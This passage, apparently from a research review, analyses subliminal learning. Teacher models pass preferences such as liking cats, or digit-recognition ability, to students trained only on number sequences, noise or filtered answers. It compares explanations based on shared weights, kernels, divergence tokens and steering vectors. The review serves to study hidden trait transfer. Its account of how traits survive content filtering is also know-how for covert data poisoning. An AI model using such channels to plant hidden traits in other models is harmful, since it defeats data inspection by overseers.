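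A student with a new auxiliary head but the teacher's original hidden layers is an intermediate case. Its features resemble the teacher's, so training can move its auxiliary head towards the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues use this to explain why a little transfer remains. They cannot explain why this student's accuracy at first falls as they add auxiliary outputs.

A direct test would repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with new hidden layers and the original heads. They used 20 auxiliary outputs and 100 features, so about a fifth of the signal should remain and the student should beat chance. If it did not, that would count against the explanation based on heads, at least for that network. The existing results already make "strict prerequisite" too strong a description. However, matching heads are themselves shared starting weights, which two independently initialized networks would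 not have.

### Starting weights in language models

Language models trained from different starting weights can still transmit preferences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those that did.

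| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

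In every row, far more runs exceeded all the controls than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require shared starting weights here either. Shared starting weights made the effect much larger in Pythia, but gave no clear advantage in OLMo when the pretraining data differed. OLMo models with the same starting weights but different data had a median gain of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for models that shared neither, and 37% of runs exceeded every control in both cases. The researchers also found that some published models described as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they retrained two models for this comparison.

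*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, numbers from the 7B model raised the 7B student's preference for cats by 65.7 points, but the changes in students of other sizes ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 points. These null results are compatible with the small effects in the table, which appeared in a minority of runs across a wide range of training settings.

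Transfer between different models is more reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including animal names. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary distillation of the animal tokens.

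Separately trained language models don't start with the same readout, but training on similar text could make their readouts more alike. Brockers and colleagues point to evidence of this within the Llama-3 family. If transfer depends on matching outputs, the similarity of two models' readouts should predict how much transfers between them, even after accounting for the similarity of their hidden layers.

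### Why noise teaches better than real images

Li and colleagues found that students learned more about digits from random noise than from real digit images. They explain that structured images reach only a few feature directions, so the feature kernel K_g between those images and the task images is close to zero. On their account, noise, which they call a "broadband probe", excites every direction and keeps the kernel away from zero.

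They inferred this from the students' accuracy and did not report measurements of the kernel. For their network, which has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, we can work out its size. K_g is diagonal, and its entry for a neuron that is active on both inputs is x_o · x_u + 1, where the 1 comes from the bias. MNIST images have 784 pixels, with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives the following inner products with a digit image:

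| Distillation input | Inner product with a digit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.5 | 51 on average | Poor or none |
| Digit with shuffled pixels | about 13 on average | Poor or none |
| Another digit | at least 13 on average | Moderate |
| Uniform noise between −1 and 1 | 0 on average, typically about ±5 | Best |

Kernel entries are typically smallest for the inputs from which the student learns most. The feature kernel between different real digits is not near zero. The kernel between a constant image and digits is large, but the student learns almost nothing from the constant image.

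A better explanation is that noise covers the input space more evenly. A constant image always produces the same teacher outputs, so the student learns to match only one list of numbers. Digit images vary a lot in some directions and little in others, so the kernel matrix has some very small eigenvalues, and the student learns slowly along the corresponding directions. Noise varies equally in all pixel directions, which makes learning speeds more even.

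Training for longer can test the coverage explanation. Students trained on digit images should gradually catch up if small eigenvalues are the problem, but the gap should remain if digit images cannot reach the necessary feature directions at all. All images in the comparison should also have the same norm, since the norm of the uniform noise images is about 1.7 times that of the digits.

Brockers and colleagues found that a convolutional student learned more from Perlin noise, which has smooth patches, than from independently random pixels, so evenly spread noise is not always best. Convolutional layers respond to local patterns, and independent pixels activate them less reliably. The best input therefore depends on the architecture. Unlike a general preference for randomness, a kernel calculation can take the architecture into account.

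Zhang and Chen used the Jacobian to calculate how much of the teacher's task-relevant parameter change the copied outputs reveal, which is a more direct measure than accuracy. Their two experiments used different outputs and hidden tasks as well as different inputs, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. Repeating the calculation with only the images changed would test the claim about noise.

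### Numbers, random words and medical questions

Li and colleagues also tested their ideas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told a teacher to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of the answers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose cats 91.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose cats 2.9% of the time, so fine-tuning on lists of numbers was not enough by itself to cause the preference.

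They then changed the teacher's prompts and removed any answer that mentioned cats:

| Prompts for the teacher | Student chooses cats |
|---|---|
| Continue a list of numbers | 90.8% |
| Respond to a string of random English words | 63.1% |
| Answer a medical question | 34.3% |

Li and colleagues read this order as support for the broadband explanation. However, the conditions differ in more than the range of features that the prompts excite. The medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so the teacher answered each one hundreds of times. The teacher also has little freedom when it describes the symptoms of pneumonia in one sentence, whereas many continuations of an arbitrary list of numbers are equally good, so a slight preference can more easily affect which numbers it chooses.

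To distinguish between these explanations, one could train students on the teacher's full probabilities at each position in a fixed set of texts. The teacher would no longer choose the text, and one could vary the number of distinct prompts independently of their subject. Computing the kernel between each set of texts and the question about animals would show whether the kernel ranks the sets correctly.

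### Is the vocabulary matrix nearly a scaled identity?

A language model has no separate auxiliary head, so Li and colleagues treat its readout W as the auxiliary head, and WᵀW replaces W_hᵀW_h in the middle of the chained kernel. They argue, without reporting measurements of W, that WᵀW is nearly a multiple of the identity because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of features. They call the readout a "lossless pass-through filter".

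The argument works moderately well for random matrices. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 features, the eigenvalues of WᵀW would range from about 0.67 to 1.39 times their average. With 32,000 tokens, the range would be 0.41 to 1.84. But training makes the rows of W depend on each other, so the law of large numbers for independent entries no longer applies.

Even a weak direction common to the rows of W breaks the approximation. Suppose all rows have length one and their average pairwise cosine is 0.05. With 4,096 features, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is then at least 0.05 × 4,096 ≈ 205 times the average eigenvalue. The matrix can still have full rank, in which case no feature direction disappears completely, but some pass through far more strongly than others.

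The softmax causes a further problem. In this experiment, the student trains on sampled tokens with cross-entropy, so its average error is the difference between two probability vectors, not between two logit vectors. To first order, the matrix in the middle of the chain is therefore

Wᵀ S W, with S = diag(π) − ππᵀ

where π contains the predicted probabilities. If k tokens share all the probability, S has rank k − 1. A model that writes numbers one digit at a time might choose among ten digits and a comma. It then passes on at most ten directions at that position, however large its vocabulary is. Many positions can together cover more directions, as many noise images do in the digit experiment, but the size of the vocabulary does not remove the bottleneck.

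In another experiment, Li and colleagues bypassed the readout by having students copy k randomly chosen coordinates of the 3,584 in the teacher's last hidden state. The teacher chose cats 90.1% of the time.

| Coordinates copied | Student chooses cats |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50 to 63% |
| 500 | about 88% |

If two to five coordinates can transmit much of the preference, a lossless readout is not needed to explain why students acquire it. This suggests that the claim about W is unnecessary, although it does not test the claim. An analyst who wants to keep the scaled-identity step should compute the eigenvalues of WᵀSW at the positions in the training data, or at least those of WᵀW.

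The number experiment also differs from the theory in that its teacher got its preference from a prompt, so the teacher's weights are the same as the student's starting weights. The chained kernel multiplies the effect of a change in the teacher's weights, and here that change is zero. To cover this experiment, the theory needs some way to represent the prompt as a change in parameters.

### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

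A steering vector can supply the missing parameter change. It is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations, usually to make a behaviour more likely. If the prompt "you love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding a vector v, we can treat the added vector as a parameter that the prompt changes from zero to v. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on the number data with respect to this parameter. With squared loss, a student that trains only this vector takes a first step of ηJᵀJv, whose inner product with v cannot be negative, so the guarantee for shared starting weights applies again.

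*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* supports this explanation with experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with and without the prompt about the trait, and the student's vector is the average change in its activations caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher generated numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, even with the prompt in place. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it in Qwen.

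*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) instead examined which training tokens carry the signal. Brockers and colleagues classed around 5% of the tokens as divergence tokens, meaning that teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens at those positions. Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer, and fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce transfer.

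The two explanations can both be right. Divergence tokens identify where the student's loss derivative contains information about the teacher's preference, while a steering vector describes what the student learns from that information. At other positions, a biased and an unbiased teacher would give the student the same target.

The signal does not always depend on particular positions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers, which removed any connection with the prompt or the preceding numbers. In Pythia-160M models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo-1B. In earlier experiments with larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. How often each number appears seems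 to matter more in some models than in others.

Researchers also disagree about whether prompts act like steering vectors. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared prompted teachers with teachers that had a steering vector added directly, using Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Students of steered teachers learned the vector, with a clear peak at the layer where it had been added to the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the same preferences but showed no such peak.

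Part of this conflict may come from how the studies defined the vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", so it may not match the effect of a prompt about loving cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* used the prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a new vector directly on each set of numbers, which worked better than LoRA on data from steered teachers and failed on data from prompted teachers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also failed to recover a vector from prompted teachers' data in preliminary experiments. Running both extraction methods on the same models and data would show whether the definition explains the disagreement.

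Some abilities seem to need more than one vector. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the best steering vector raised accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 48.8%, while the strongest subliminal student reached 59.8%. On another task, predicting the outputs of a random network, a tuned vector did as well as the student.

The digit network is a clearer exception to the steering explanation. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the input, much as a neuron's bias does, and training only the biases left students near 10% accuracy. A constant change can make a model favour cats in many contexts, but recognising digits requires different changes for different images. The result therefore limits the steering explanation to certain traits but does not refute it for animal preferences. It also makes the digit experiment an imperfect model of subliminal learning in language models.

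The studies also disagree about optimisers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of preferences with plain gradient descent or full fine-tuning, and suggested that Adam is needed to stop a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning together, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Transfer therefore does not always require Adam or LoRA, though they may make it easier to produce.

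Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights before the experiment, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the link between numbers and animals doesn't depend on meaningful associations, such as nine with the nine lives of a cat, since noise should have weakened those. Under the chained kernel, accidental links can work because the student's update passes back through the same random connections that shaped the teacher's outputs. Giving the teacher and student different noise would test this explanation, because their connections would no longer match.

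An analyst can also use the kernel to compare the two main explanations. For each training token, the analyst can take the dot product of the gradient of its loss and the gradient of the preference for cats, then subtract the same quantity for tokens from an unbiased teacher. If divergence tokens transmit the preference, they should account for most of the difference. Repeating the calculation with a steering vector as the only trainable parameter would show how much of the predicted change a single vector can produce. Both calculations would need to be repeated during training, since a result at the starting weights may not hold later.
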